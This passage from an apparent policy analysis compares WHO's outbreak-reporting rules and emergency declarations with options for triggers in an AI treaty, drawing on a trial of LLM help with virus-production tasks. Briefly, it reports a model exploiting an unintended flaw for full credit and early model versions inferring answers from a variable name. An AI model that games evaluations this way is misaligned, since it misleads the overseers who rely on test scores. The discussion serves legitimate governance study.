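The best evidence on whether AI helps novices in the laboratory comes from a randomised trial by Hong and colleagues, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work either with AI models and the internet or with the internet alone. The participants attempted tasks that together resembled producing a virus from its genetic sequence. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet-only group.

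With so few completions, the trial could detect only a very large effect. If 6.6% of people succeed without AI, a model would have to raise the rate to roughly 22% for a trial of this size to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. The trial would probably have missed a doubling of the success rate, even though a doubling would matter a great deal to anyone worried about biological weapons.

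A secondary analysis pooled the individual tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data fit anything from a moderate hindrance to a large benefit. Assessors could cite the main result to support an existing view that the models were harmless, or the secondary estimate to support a view that they were dangerous.

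The trial also tested only the models available in mid-2025. Laboratory results take months to collect and analyse, and by then developers have usually released more capable models. Staff would have to judge how far an old result applies to a new model, or make the developer wait while they ran another trial. A larger trial would narrow the interval but take longer and cost more.

### Would different experts agree?

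Experts can reach very different conclusions from the same evidence. In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein describe an insurance company whose underwriters priced the same cases independently. Executives expected two underwriters to differ by about 10%, but the median difference was 55%. The underwriters were professionals doing routine work, and they had far more past cases to learn from than anyone assessing AI systems has.

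Disagreement about AI is larger. In a 2022 forecasting tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%. The median "superforecaster", someone with a record of accurate predictions on other subjects, put it at 0.38%. Months of debate did little to narrow the gap. An eightfold difference could easily decide a case. In the earlier invented example, a pause was worthwhile if the chance of danger was above about 9%, so an assessor who said 3% would let a model continue and one who said 24% would stop it.

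Agreement would not guarantee accuracy either. The same institute surveyed biosecurity experts and forecasters on when AI would match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Most expected this to happen after 2030, but a model tested in 2025 had already done it.

The IDEA protocol, which Hemming and colleagues described in 2018, is one of several methods that can make group judgments more consistent. Each expert privately gives an estimate and a range. The group then sees all the estimates and discusses the reasons for any differences. Each expert privately revises their estimate, and the organisers average the results. The private rounds stop people from just following the most senior person. Averaging the estimates of *n* independent experts reduces their random errors by a factor of √*n*, so nine experts have about a third of the random error of one. It doesn't reduce errors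 that they all share, such as underestimating how fast AI improves.

The "classical model" of risk analyst Roger Cooke goes further by testing the experts. They answer questions whose answers the organisers already know, and experts who give accurate and informative ranges get more weight. In a 2017 review of 33 studies, Colson and Cooke found that weighting experts this way usually gave better results than treating them equally. But the test questions need to resemble the real one, and nobody has a set of past AI catastrophes and near misses to draw them from.

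An agency could instead have its staff predict test results before each evaluation and record how accurate they were. AISI's prediction that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy would have counted against whoever made it. These records would show which staff understood the technology best, though someone who predicts test results well may still misjudge what those results mean for the world.

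### Dependence and pressure

Staff can judge only the evidence they get, and most of it belongs to developers. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI decides whether a model warrants outside testing. When the UK institute tested Astra on long simulated cyberattacks, up to 80% of the summaries of the model's reasoning were missing, and the institute could not complete some of its planned tests. A treaty could give staff a right of access, but they would still need the developer's engineers to explain how the model works.

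The agency would also depend on developers for recruits. The people who know most about testing advanced models often work for the companies that build them, and many agency staff would come from those companies or hope to join them later. Even honest assessors who have spent years at a company may find its way of thinking about risk natural. The agency could exclude anyone with recent ties to a developer from a case, but applying that rule strictly might leave too few competent assessors.

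Governments can apply pressure too. Most of the leading developers are in the United States or China, and either government might threaten to withhold money or cooperation over a finding that hurt its companies. The staff's formal independence would make such pressure harder to apply, but a Director-General could still anticipate the reaction and soften a conclusion before anyone complained.

Pressure can also give staff a personal reason to be too cautious. If they clear a model that then causes a disaster, everyone will know who cleared it. If they restrict a harmless one, the lost benefits are hard to see, and nobody can prove the model was harmless. But after several alarms that came to nothing, the agency could lose its credibility, so staff might then hesitate over a real danger. In both cases they would be weighing the harm an error could do to themselves as well as to the world.

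Staff can apply the same reasoning to the companies' findings. Calling Astra Critical delayed OpenAI and restricted what it could sell, which makes the finding more believable, although a reputation for powerful models also has some commercial value. Findings that a model has not crossed a threshold deserve more suspicion, because the company benefits from them. OpenAI's safety advisers make recommendations, but its leadership makes the final decision.

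### The arguments for and against relying on judgment

The best argument for judgment is that people can notice when a test has gone wrong. In one ExploitBench task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then used a different flaw from its training data to gain full control of the target. The automatic scoring gave full credit for such control, but OpenAI's staff saw that the score might overstate Astra's ability and built a better test. In a biology test, OpenAI found that some early versions of the model had inferred how many answers were correct from a variable name containing "single_true". Staff who read the model's working can catch such problems without knowing in advance what to look for. They can also respond to a danger that no existing test covers, whereas a fixed trigger would first have to be amended.

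The best argument against judgment is that staff may never find out whether they were right. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, two psychologists who had long disagreed about expert intuition, concluded in 2009 that it becomes reliable only in fairly regular environments where people get good feedback. Weather forecasters get such feedback every day. If an agency restricts a model, nobody sees what the model would have done. If it clears a model and no harm follows, the model may have been safe, its safeguards may have worked, or nobody may have tried to misuse it. Staff could spend years making findings and become more confident without becoming more accurate. Developers also could not predict the findings, and governments could not check them.

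How much this matters depends on the type of finding. OpenAI's experts could show that Astra was able to break into a browser by having it do so, and the browser's makers could confirm that the flaws were real. Staff can't demonstrate in the same way that a model lacks a capability. Both companies' findings on novel weapons were of this second kind, and they rested on low scores in indirect tests or on the opinions of a few experts. A treaty agency would have to make the same kind of finding every time it cleared a model for release.

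## Disease lists and the notification algorithm in the International Health Regulations

The International Health Regulations, a treaty that binds nearly 200 states, use both a fixed list and case-by-case judgment to determine which outbreaks a government must report to the World Health Organization (WHO). Governments must report every case of a few listed diseases. For anything else that might threaten other countries, national officials answer four questions, and the answers determine whether they have to report it.

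### Why the old list failed

The 1969 version of the regulations relied only on a list of diseases. After smallpox was eradicated, the list contained only cholera, plague and yellow fever. It was a bright-line trigger because a government had to report each case, whether or not it endangered anyone abroad.

In November 2002, severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), a pneumonia caused by a previously unknown coronavirus, began to spread in southern China. The regulations did not oblige China to report it, and WHO received no official account until February 2003. SARS infected about 8,100 people in more than two dozen countries and killed 774 of them. A longer list would not have helped, because it could not have included a disease that was still unknown.

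Governments adopted new regulations in 2005, and these came into force in June 2007. Governments must now report any event that may constitute a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC), which only WHO's Director-General can declare. Such an event can be a chemical or radiological accident as well as a disease. Governments no longer have to report every case of cholera, plague or yellow fever, according to WHO's *Notification and other reporting requirements under the IHR (2005)*.

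### The lists and the four questions

Annex 2 of the regulations sets out how officials decide what to report. The flowchart in WHO's *Decision instrument for the assessment and notification of events* sorts events into three groups:

| Event | What the government must do |
|---|---|
| A case of smallpox, polio, SARS or human influenza of a new subtype | Notify WHO |
| An event involving cholera, pneumonic plague, yellow fever, Ebola, Lassa, Marburg, West Nile fever or a disease of special regional concern, such as dengue | Answer the four questions |
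| Any other event of potential international concern, including one of unknown cause | Answer the four questions |

The questions are:

1. Is the impact on public health serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

The government must notify WHO if the answer to at least two of the four questions is yes. Of the 16 possible combinations of answers, 11 require notification, so the rule favours reporting. Officials have 48 hours to assess an urgent event and another 24 hours to notify WHO.

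The second list therefore constrains officials less than the first. It requires them to assess an Ebola outbreak, but it does not determine the result.

Even the first list needs some interpretation. WHO's case definitions determine what counts as a case of SARS, much as counting rules determine how many FLOP a training run used. The influenza entry covers viruses that nobody has seen yet, as long as a laboratory can recognise them as influenza. A fixed list can thus cover new viruses only if they belong to a known family.

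### What the 2024 amendments changed

Governments amended the regulations in 2024, and the changes took effect in September 2025 for 182 of the 196 states then party to them. The first list still has four diseases, but its polio entry used to cover only wild poliovirus. It now covers polio caused by any poliovirus, according to the UK government's guidance, *International Health Regulations 2005* (2025).

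The difference matters because the oral polio vaccine contains a weakened live virus, which can regain its ability to paralyse people as it spreads through a poorly vaccinated population. WHO's *Statement of the Forty-Third Meeting of the Polio IHR Emergency Committee* (2025) reports 143 cases from vaccine-derived viruses and 28 from wild virus by mid-September 2025. The old entry left out about five in six of those cases. Officials could still decide to notify them using the four questions, so the open-ended part of the rule partly made up for an outdated list.

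The amended text, published by the Council of the EU, also names clusters of severe acute respiratory disease of unknown or novel cause among the events that officials must assess. Officials already had to assess events of unknown cause, so this addition is mostly a reminder. Governments did not add COVID-19 or mpox to either list, although both had led to declared emergencies.

### Working through a new outbreak

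Suppose a hospital reports nine patients with severe pneumonia. Two have died, and three are nurses who cared for the first patients. Influenza tests are negative, and SARS test results will take five days.

The first list does not apply yet, because no laboratory has confirmed a listed disease. But officials cannot simply wait for the results, since a cluster of unknown cause has to go through the four questions:

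| Question | What officials know | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Serious impact? | Two people have died and hospital staff are ill | Yes |
| Unusual or unexpected? | The cause is unknown, and nurses rarely catch severe pneumonia from patients | Yes |
| Risk of international spread? | It seems to pass between people, but no known patient has travelled | Unclear |
| Risk of travel or trade restrictions? | Other governments have not heard of the cluster | Unclear |

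Two answers are yes, so the government must notify WHO within three days of the hospital's report, before the SARS results arrive. Officials don't need to answer the last two questions. If the tests later confirm SARS, the case falls under the first list, which requires notification whatever the answers are.

If nobody had died and all nine patients were elderly people who fell ill in winter, officials could reasonably doubt that the cluster's impact was serious. They might still call it unusual because they didn't know the cause. The decision may then depend on whether the risk of international spread is "significant", which Annex 2 doesn't define with a number. An official who considers a 5% chance significant might notify WHO of a cluster that an official who requires 20% would not report.

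If only one answer is yes, officials do not notify WHO at this stage but must reassess the event as they learn more. They can also consult WHO in confidence, an option intended partly for cases with too little information to answer the questions. This lets the government get advice without first deciding that the event may be an international emergency.

### How consistently officials apply the rule

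The main test of consistency is a survey commissioned by WHO and reported in *Should this event be notified to the World Health Organization?* (2011). Haustein, Hollmeyer and colleagues sent ten invented events to the national focal points of 193 states, the offices that governments designate to communicate with WHO. Between November 2009 and January 2010, 142 focal points replied. For each event, they answered the four questions and judged whether the regulations required notification.

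For six of the events, between 76% and 91% of respondents would have notified WHO. For the other four, the most common answer got only 54% to 60%, not much above an even split.

Seven public health experts judged the same events, and the researchers counted an answer as correct if at least five experts agreed on it. For the five events that the experts would have reported, a median of 82% of focal points agreed with them. For the four they would not have reported, the median was 51%. The experts could not agree on the tenth event, an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease, which mainly affects livestock. The rule was therefore much better at getting officials to report important events than at getting them to leave out unimportant ones.

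Respondents departed from the rule in 15% of assessments, making a notification decision that did not match their answers to the four questions, and 64% of respondents did so at least once. They considered at least two criteria met in 71% of assessments but judged only 66% of events notifiable.

These departures from the rule seem to have made respondents more accurate. The typical respondent correctly left out two of the four events that the experts would not have reported. Applying the rule strictly would have reduced this to one and would not have caught significantly more of the important events.

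### Listed diseases and open-ended events

The survey offers only weak support for the idea that people agree much more on listed diseases, because only one of its events, a case of wild polio, was on the first list. Agreement on polio was within the 76% to 91% range, as it was for five events on neither list. At least 9% of respondents therefore failed to choose notification, even though polio required no judgment of the risk. The survey may have confused some of them by asking everyone to answer the four questions about polio when the answers made no difference.

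Respondents did not always agree about diseases on the second list either. They were almost evenly divided over a moderate rise in dengue cases, although dengue is one of the list's examples. They agreed much more about a SARS-like pneumonia that had killed health workers, even though its cause was unknown. Agreement seems to have depended at least as much on how obvious the danger was as on whether the disease was listed.

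Haustein and colleagues argue that complete agreement on whether a rise in dengue is serious would require numerical thresholds. Over roughly the same period, Anema, Druyts and colleagues (2012) surveyed 133 focal points and interviewed 29 for *Descriptive review and evaluation of the functioning of the International Health Regulations*. Half of those surveyed said disease-specific thresholds for the number of new cases would make Annex 2 easier to use, though 95% already found it always or usually useful for deciding whether to notify WHO.

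Officials found the instrument better suited to some dangers than others. In the survey by Anema and colleagues, 88% considered it fully relevant to smallpox, compared with 45% for chemical contamination and 27% for diseases among animals. While 95% had access to data on new influenza subtypes, only 29% had access to data on radiological spills. Such gaps can limit the usefulness of a broadly worded duty to report, because the responsible office may never learn of an event.

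### Testing the questions on past outbreaks

Ten invented events are too few to show how accurate the rule is. *Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases* (Edelstein, Heymann and colleagues, 2012) tested the rule on 175 real events, such as the appearance of a new pathogen or of drug resistance in a known one. One investigator answered the four questions for each event using only information available at the time. Three experts then judged, with hindsight, whether each event had been of international concern.

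| | Of international concern | Not of international concern | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule requires notification | 44 | 80 | 124 |
| Rule does not require notification | 2 | 49 | 51 |
| Total | 46 | 129 | 175 |

The rule flagged 44 of the 46 important events (96%) but correctly left out only 49 of the other 129 (38%). About 35% of the notifications would have concerned important events, compared with 26% if governments had reported all 175 events. The four questions therefore made the reports only somewhat more informative.

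Edelstein and colleagues consider this trade-off acceptable while notifications are few, because missing a dangerous outbreak is much worse than reading an unnecessary report. They also note that officials would normally filter out trivial events before using the instrument, which should raise the share of useful reports.

The investigator's answers matched the experts' view of what happened in 50% of events for seriousness, 58% for unusualness, 81% for international spread and 96% for travel or trade restrictions. Edelstein and colleagues attribute the low agreement on the first two questions to their broad wording, and suggest tightening it if WHO needs fewer false alarms. The high agreement on restrictions may only mean that they are rare, so "no" is nearly always right. In the survey by Haustein and colleagues, however, respondents disagreed most often about international spread. These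 officials had to judge that risk without knowing how the outbreak would end, as they do when they use the rule.

Vague criteria produce disagreement and false alarms, but both groups of researchers warn that tighter wording could keep officials from reporting dangers the drafters did not foresee. The SARS-like pneumonia case shows that officials can agree on an unfamiliar event when the warning signs are strong. Neither study shows that they would agree when the signs are weak or technical, as the first signs of a dangerous AI system might be.

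### Whether governments report at all

These studies measured officials' views on what governments should report, not actual reporting. A WHO audit from the same period found that focal points were not yet a major source of early information. Haustein and colleagues doubt that Annex 2 was the cause, because respondents recognised important events well. They point instead to weak disease surveillance, poor communication within governments, and political and economic pressure.

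Under the algorithm's fourth question, a risk of trade restrictions counts towards notification, but it also gives a government a reason not to report. When Anema and colleagues asked focal points about contacting WHO's offices early, 28% worried about unnecessary media attention, 25% about alarming their own government and 18% about needless restrictions on trade or travel, while 42% had none of the concerns listed.

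Many focal points cannot notify WHO on their own authority. In the same survey, 40% needed clearance from two or three people or offices, which contributed to delays. The British focal point needs approval from the health ministry even for a disease on the first list. A fixed list removes the official's discretion over whether a case is notifiable, but a minister can still delay the report.

When a government does not report an outbreak, WHO can partly compensate by collecting reports from other sources and asking the government to verify them. The government must begin doing so within 24 hours. On 31 December 2019, WHO staff noticed a public statement by health authorities in Wuhan about a cluster of pneumonia cases. They asked China about it the next day and received information on 3 January. If a government refuses to cooperate, WHO can share what it knows with other states, but the regulations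 set no penalty.

Annex 2 is therefore a closer model for deciding which AI incidents governments should report to one another than for how an agency's staff should make findings about AI capabilities. The United States and China could use a short list and a few questions to decide what to report through the direct channel they have agreed on. The health studies suggest that such a rule would catch most of the obvious dangers but also produce many unnecessary reports. The officials answering the questions would work for the governments whose companies had caused the incidents, so an agency would also need its own sources.

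## When the WHO Director-General decides that an emergency exists

Once WHO knows of an outbreak, its Director-General may have to decide whether it is a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC). No list or formula determines the answer. Directors-General declared eight PHEICs between 2009 and 2024, and Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, who has held the post since 2017, declared another in May 2026. These decisions are probably the closest parallel to an AI agency head's finding that a system is dangerous.

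### Criteria and procedure

The regulations define a PHEIC as "an extraordinary event" that endangers public health in other states through the international spread of disease and may require a coordinated international response. They set no minimum number of cases, deaths or countries. WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) contains the current text of Article 12, which sets out the procedure:

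1. The Director-General reviews the available information, especially from the affected government, and forms a preliminary view.
2. If he or she thinks the event is a PHEIC, the Director-General consults that government.
3. If the two agree, the Director-General asks an Emergency Committee of outside experts what to recommend to governments.
4. If they do not agree within 48 hours, the Director-General asks the committee whether there is an emergency, and then makes the final decision.

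An affected government can slow a declaration but not veto it. It can put its case to the committee but may not ask for the meeting to be postponed, and other governments have no vote.

The committee only advises the Director-General, who has a good deal of influence over it. He or she sets its agenda and picks its members from a roster of experts, including at least one nominated by an affected state.

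Article 12 also requires the Director-General to consider the committee's advice, along with the affected government's information, the four questions in Annex 2, the scientific evidence and the risks. This could mean that the committee has to meet before any declaration, as it always did until 2026. But under the third step, the Director-General needs the committee's advice only on recommendations, and only after agreeing with the government that there is an emergency.

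The 2024 amendments added a higher level, the pandemic emergency. A PHEIC reaches this level if its cause is a communicable disease and all of the following are true:

- the disease has spread widely to and within several states, or is at high risk of doing so
- it is exceeding the capacity of their health systems, or is at high risk of doing so
- it is causing substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so
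- it requires rapid, equitable and enhanced international action, involving the whole of government and society

The amendments have bound most states since September 2025. Four states that had rejected an earlier set had another year before the new ones took effect for them, unless they rejected these too. The new level, a pandemic emergency, changes little by itself, because the Director-General can issue the same kinds of recommendation for any PHEIC. It would have more effect under the Pandemic Agreement that WHO's members adopted in 2025, which would require participating manufacturers to offer WHO a share of their vaccines and medicines during a pandemic emergency.

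### June 2019: the committee sees little to gain

An Ebola outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in August 2018 had caused more than 2,000 cases by June 2019, when it spread to Uganda. The committee had already advised against a declaration twice. According to WHO's *Statement on the meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005) Emergency Committee* (2019), it did so again on 14 June, although its members disagreed among themselves. It accepted that the outbreak was extraordinary and had spread internationally, but it thought formal recommendations would not improve the response, and concluded that the outbreak did not meet all three criteria. Tedros accepted this advice.

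The committee's reason does not fit the third criterion well. The criterion is met if an event may require a coordinated international response, and one was already under way. Responders lacked $54 million of the $98 million they needed through July, and the committee urged other countries to contribute more. The committee seems to have asked instead whether a declaration would be useful. It had debated the possible unintended consequences, and it repeated its earlier advice against travel and trade restrictions, so it may have feared that a declaration would lead some governments to impose them.

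The committee let its opinion of the consequence influence its finding. Staff at an AI agency might do the same if a treaty attached a severe restriction to a capability finding. If they thought the restriction excessive, they could avoid it by not making the finding, and the council would then get a misleading account of what the system could do.

On 17 July the committee changed its advice and Tedros declared a PHEIC, after a case in Goma, a large Congolese city on the border with Rwanda. The Goma case made further spread more likely, but the disease had already crossed a border in June, so it is hard to see from the definition alone why the outbreak qualified only in July.

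A lower level of alert might have given the committee another option. During the negotiations on the 2024 amendments, governments considered an "early action alert" for events that fell short of a PHEIC, but the final text added only a level above a PHEIC.

### July 2022: Tedros overrules a divided committee

By late July 2022, countries had reported more than 16,000 cases of mpox, a viral disease that causes a painful rash, but only five deaths. Most of these countries had rarely or never seen the disease before. When the committee met on 21 July, nine members opposed a declaration and six supported one, according to figures Tedros gave to reporters. Two days later he declared a PHEIC, the first time a Director-General had done so without the committee's support.

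The members who opposed a declaration noted that the disease was rarely fatal and mostly affected men who have sex with men, whom a declaration might stigmatise. Those in favour thought the outbreak met the criteria and that cases would probably keep rising. Tedros said the virus was spreading rapidly in new ways that scientists did not understand well enough.

If two of the nine opponents had changed their minds, a majority of eight to seven would have favored a declaration. With a split this close, the result of a binding vote could have depended on which experts the Director-General happened to appoint. Leaving the decision to one person avoids this problem but makes the result depend on that person's judgment.

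### May 2026: a declaration before the committee meets

On 15 May 2026, Congo and Uganda confirmed outbreaks of Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus, a relatively rare member of the Ebola family. Tedros declared a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) on 17 May, the date on WHO's formal statement, *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). However, a WHO outbreak notice (2026) gives the date as 16 May, and allAfrica's *DRC-Uganda Ebola Emergency Followed IHR Procedures* quotes Tedros as saying 18 May.

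The statement reports 8 laboratory-confirmed cases, 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths in Ituri, a province in north-eastern Congo. Uganda had confirmed two more cases in its capital, Kampala, both in people who had travelled from Congo. At least four health workers in the affected part of Congo had died with symptoms suggesting a disease like Ebola.

WHO inferred from this evidence that the outbreak was probably much larger than the number of confirmed cases. Eight of the first 13 samples had tested positive. If those samples were typical of the 246 suspected cases, the interval formula used earlier for test scores would put the true share with Ebola between 36% and 82%, or roughly 90 to 200 cases. The samples may not have been typical, since health workers tend to start by testing the patients who seem most likely to have Ebola.

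The Kampala cases also suggested that the outbreak was larger than had been detected, because there was no apparent link between the two patients. If, hypothetically, one in 100 infected people travelled to Kampala and was diagnosed there, two such cases would suggest about 200 infections.

A simple numerical trigger could easily have missed this emergency. If the regulations had required 100 confirmed cases, the ten confirmed by 17 May would have fallen far short. Three days later, WHO (2026) reported 51 confirmed cases in Congo and almost 600 suspected ones. Congo had only two laboratories for the outbreak at first, so the confirmed count depended partly on how fast they could work. A threshold of 200 suspected cases would have been crossed by 17 May, but it would also produce more false alarms, because the early symptoms of Ebola resemble those of malaria.

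Tedros gave a reason for each part of the definition:

- The event was extraordinary because of its uncertain size, the clusters of deaths, the fighting in the region, and the lack of any approved vaccine or treatment for this virus.
- It threatened other states because it had already reached Uganda, and Congo's other neighbours were at high risk.
- It required international coordination to establish how far the virus had spread and to expand the response.

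He also found that the event was not a pandemic emergency, but gave no reason in the statement. The statement originally included a confirmed case in Kinshasa, Congo's capital. WHO corrected it the same day, after further tests on the patient were negative. The correction did not affect the finding, which rested on much other evidence. One false positive might have mattered more under a rule that counted the provinces with a confirmed case.

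Tedros said he had consulted both countries' health ministers and that no Director-General had ever declared a PHEIC without first convening a committee. "I did not do this lightly," he told the World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of WHO's members, according to EMJ's *79th WHA*. WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) reports that the committee met on 19 May and that its advice aligned with both of his findings. This is some reassurance, though perhaps not much, because experts he selected might be reluctant to contradict him two days after a public declaration.

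| | Ebola, June 2019 | Mpox, July 2022 | Ebola, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known cases | Over 2,000 | Over 16,000 | 10 confirmed, 246 suspected |
| International spread | To Uganda | Worldwide | To Uganda |
| Committee's advice | Against, with differing views | Nine against, six in favour | In favour, after the declaration |
| Director-General's decision | No PHEIC | PHEIC | PHEIC |

Acting before the committee met saved only two days, and Tedros could perhaps have convened it sooner. Committees had caused longer delays by advising against a declaration. In 2019 a month passed between the June meeting and the declaration, and in 2022 it took another month to declare a PHEIC for mpox after the committee's first meeting advised against it. A Director-General willing to overrule the committee can avoid such delays without bypassing it.

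### What the later toll shows

By mid-November, Congo's outbreak had reached more than 11,000 cases and 5,400 deaths, according to a joint statement by international agencies in allAfrica's *Six Months On, Accessing Hard-to-Reach Communities Key to Halting Ebola Outbreak* (2026). Reported cases were rising by 400 to 500 a week. The 2018–2020 outbreak, previously Congo's largest, had 3,481 cases and 2,299 deaths, as Daily Sabah's *DRC's Ebola crisis deepens as WHO maintains international emergency* notes.

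The toll is strong evidence that the outbreak was much larger than it looked in May. It also supports the finding that the event was extraordinary and dangerous to other countries, since cases later appeared in Kenya and Nigeria as well. But it does not show whether the declaration helped, because nobody knows how many people would have died without it, or if Tedros had waited two days for the committee.

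The toll does not show that the declaration failed, either. The two countries named in the declaration had very different results. ESCMID's *Day-100 update Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak* (2026), a bulletin from a European society of infectious disease specialists, reports that Uganda had 20 confirmed cases and two deaths, and that its outbreak officially ended on 27 August. Congo's responders worked in a war zone. allAfrica reports more than 80 attacks on health care since the outbreak began, and says that one attack on a town caused responders to lose track of over 1,000 people exposed to the virus. Some health workers had reportedly not been paid since August, which led to strikes.

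A decision also has to be judged on the evidence available at the time. If the outbreak had ended after 50 cases, the evidence on 17 May would have been the same, and a declaration would have been just as reasonable. The mpox emergency ended in May 2023 with about 140 reported deaths, but that alone doesn't make the 2022 declaration a false alarm. Cases fell after people changed their behaviour and many were vaccinated, and the declaration may have encouraged both.

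To check how accurate Directors-General are, researchers would need a study like the one by Edelstein and colleagues, who applied the notification rule to 175 past events. It would have to include outbreaks that a Director-General considered but did not declare emergencies, as well as those declared. Nine declarations in 17 years are too few to estimate an error rate. An AI agency that made a few findings a year would have the same difficulty for a long time.

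### Openness to new dangers, at the cost of consistency

The broad definition of a PHEIC has let Directors-General respond, without a treaty amendment, to events as different as a new strain of influenza in 2009, birth defects linked to the Zika virus in 2016, and COVID-19 in 2020. Directors-General can also consider circumstances that a case count leaves out, such as the lack of a vaccine.

This freedom makes decisions hard to predict. Case numbers alone gave a much stronger reason to declare an emergency for the outbreak of June 2019 than for that of May 2026. Some of the difference in treatment is reasonable. In 2019 there was an effective vaccine against the virus involved, responders had been working for ten months, and cases had been falling for five weeks. In 2026 there was no approved vaccine, and nobody knew how far the virus had spread.

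The main reason the committee gave in 2019 was that recommendations would add little, which had nothing to do with how dangerous the outbreak was. The 2026 statement does not address whether a declaration would be useful, so governments cannot tell whether usefulness still matters. Tedros followed a divided committee in 2019 and overruled one in 2022. The regulations allow both, so outsiders have little basis for predicting what he will do when experts disagree.

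The broad criteria also make it easier for political pressure to influence the decision. A Director-General needs the affected government's cooperation to get information and send in staff, and has to consult it just before a decision that could damage its trade. In January 2020 the committee was divided over COVID-19, and Tedros waited until 30 January to declare a PHEIC. Critics accused him of deferring to China. An independent panel later concluded that the outbreak had probably met the criteria by 22 January. The committee's division could also explain the delay, and it would be hard to prove whether pressure played a part. With a numerical trigger, outsiders could at least compare the number of cases with the threshold, although a government could still hide cases.

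Tedros won his second and final term in May 2022. He acted without the committee's prior support twice, both times after that election, when he no longer needed governments to re-elect him. The timing could easily be a coincidence. But if the designers of an AI agency worried that seeking re-election would influence its Director-General, they could limit the post to a single term.

### A finding that brings only advice

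A PHEIC does not prohibit anything. The Director-General must issue temporary recommendations, which the regulations define as "non-binding advice". They expire after three months unless he or she extends them. Governments may impose stricter measures if these have a scientific basis and restrict travel and trade no more than necessary. A government that significantly disrupts international traffic must tell WHO within 48 hours and give its reasons. WHO can ask it to reconsider but cannot make it do so.

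In May 2026, WHO advised countries not to close their borders or restrict travel and trade. Völkerrechtsblog's *A Lesson Not Learned* (2026) reports that within days, the United States barred entry to travellers from Congo, Uganda and South Sudan, and Canada suspended immigration documents for residents of all three for 90 days. As of 22 May, WHO listed only Congo and Uganda as countries where the virus had been detected. The committee's apparent fear in 2019 therefore had some basis.

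Völkerrechtsblog, a site on international law, argues that blanket bans probably breach the regulations and discourage governments from reporting future outbreaks. It also notes that during the COVID-19 pandemic, governments cited the PHEIC in emergency decrees, and national courts considered it when they reviewed those measures. A declaration can thus have considerable influence even though its recommendations are not binding.

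Most of the harm from mistakenly declaring a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) depends on how governments choose to respond. If an AI treaty automatically imposed a prohibition when the agency's Director-General found an emergency, a mistaken finding could stop a company's work even if its government disagreed. The PHEIC procedure is therefore a better precedent for an AI alert than for an AI prohibition.

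## How each choice moves power between states and staff

Emergency declarations by the World Health Organization are not binding. If an AI agency's findings were, governments would care much more about who controls them. To see who has power over a trigger, it helps to ask who sets it, who measures against it, who grants exceptions, and what happens if nobody acts.

| | Fixed compute limit | Capability finding |
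|---|---|---|
| Who sets it? | The treaty's negotiators | Negotiators choose a broad phrase, and staff decide what it means |
| Who measures against it? | Inspectors, using developers' records | Staff, using tests they choose |
| Who grants exceptions? | Nobody, unless the treaty names someone | Staff, by not making a finding |
| What happens if nobody acts? | The limit still applies | The system stays unrestricted |

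The last question matters because a government that likes the current situation only has to prevent a decision, though negotiators may be tempted to neglect it. The answer can vary within one treaty. In the MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues, inaction blocks any run that needs American and Chinese approval. Inaction also keeps the existing limits in place, because changing them takes consensus on the Executive Council, which would at first consist of the United States and China. If staff order a pause, it lasts until they lift it or a council member vetoes it. The draft presumes that an unauthorised run above the limits aims at superintelligence, so nobody has to prove what the developer intended.

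### Why states delegate, and how they keep control

Economists developed principal-agent theory to study relationships such as the one between a company's shareholders and its managers. A principal gives an agent authority to act on its behalf, but the agent usually knows more about the work and may want different things. In *Delegation and Agency in International Organizations* (2006), Darren Hawkins, David Lake, Daniel Nielson and Michael Tierney applied the theory to international organisations, treating member states as the principal and staff as the agent. They call independent action that the principal does not want "agency slack", as when staff put in too little effort or pursue a policy of their own.

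States accept this risk because staff can build expertise that most governments lack, settle disputes, and help members out of a deadlock. Staff can also make promises more believable. If the US government declared a Chinese model dangerous, few people in Beijing would believe it, and the same would be true in reverse. Both governments might believe an agency's staff, but only if neither controlled them. Tighter state control therefore makes the staff's findings less credible to anyone who distrusts those states.

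Some scholars think "agent" is the wrong word for certain bodies. In "Agents or Trustees?" (2008), Karen Alter argued that states choose international courts for their independence and reputation, and that judges behave more like trustees than employees. An AI agency's staff would probably fall between the two, since they would make independent findings but also carry out many routine inspections.

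Hawkins and his co-authors list several ways for states to limit slack. States can write precise rules, choose staff carefully, monitor their work, let other bodies check it, and punish staff through budget cuts or dismissal. A bright-line trigger relies mainly on precise rules, while a treaty that uses capability findings has to rely more on the other methods.

The MIRI draft uses nearly all of these controls. The Executive Council appoints the Director-General for four years, renewable once, and can recall him or her. It adopts the budget, which its members pay for, and each member can veto staff decisions. But because the council acts by consensus, neither the United States nor China could dismiss a Director-General whom the other supported. Either could still block a second term, and the article that sets up the council has no procedure for a deadlock over the appointment. With controls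 this tight, staff may be more likely to be timid than to overreach.

The political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz distinguished in 1984 between monitoring by "police patrols", in which the principal regularly checks the agent's work, and by "fire alarms", in which it waits for the people affected to complain. Fire alarms take less effort, and legislators often prefer them. A developer would complain at once if an AI agency wrongly restricted its model, but would have no reason to complain if the agency wrongly cleared a dangerous one, and the eventual victims would not know about the mistake. A council that relied on complaints would therefore hear about wrongful restrictions much more than about wrongful clearances, and its staff would learn to avoid wrongful restrictions.

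### Two council members and one limit

Disagreement among the states also gives staff more freedom, because states can correct the staff only when enough of them agree how. But disagreement can stop anyone from updating a fixed limit.

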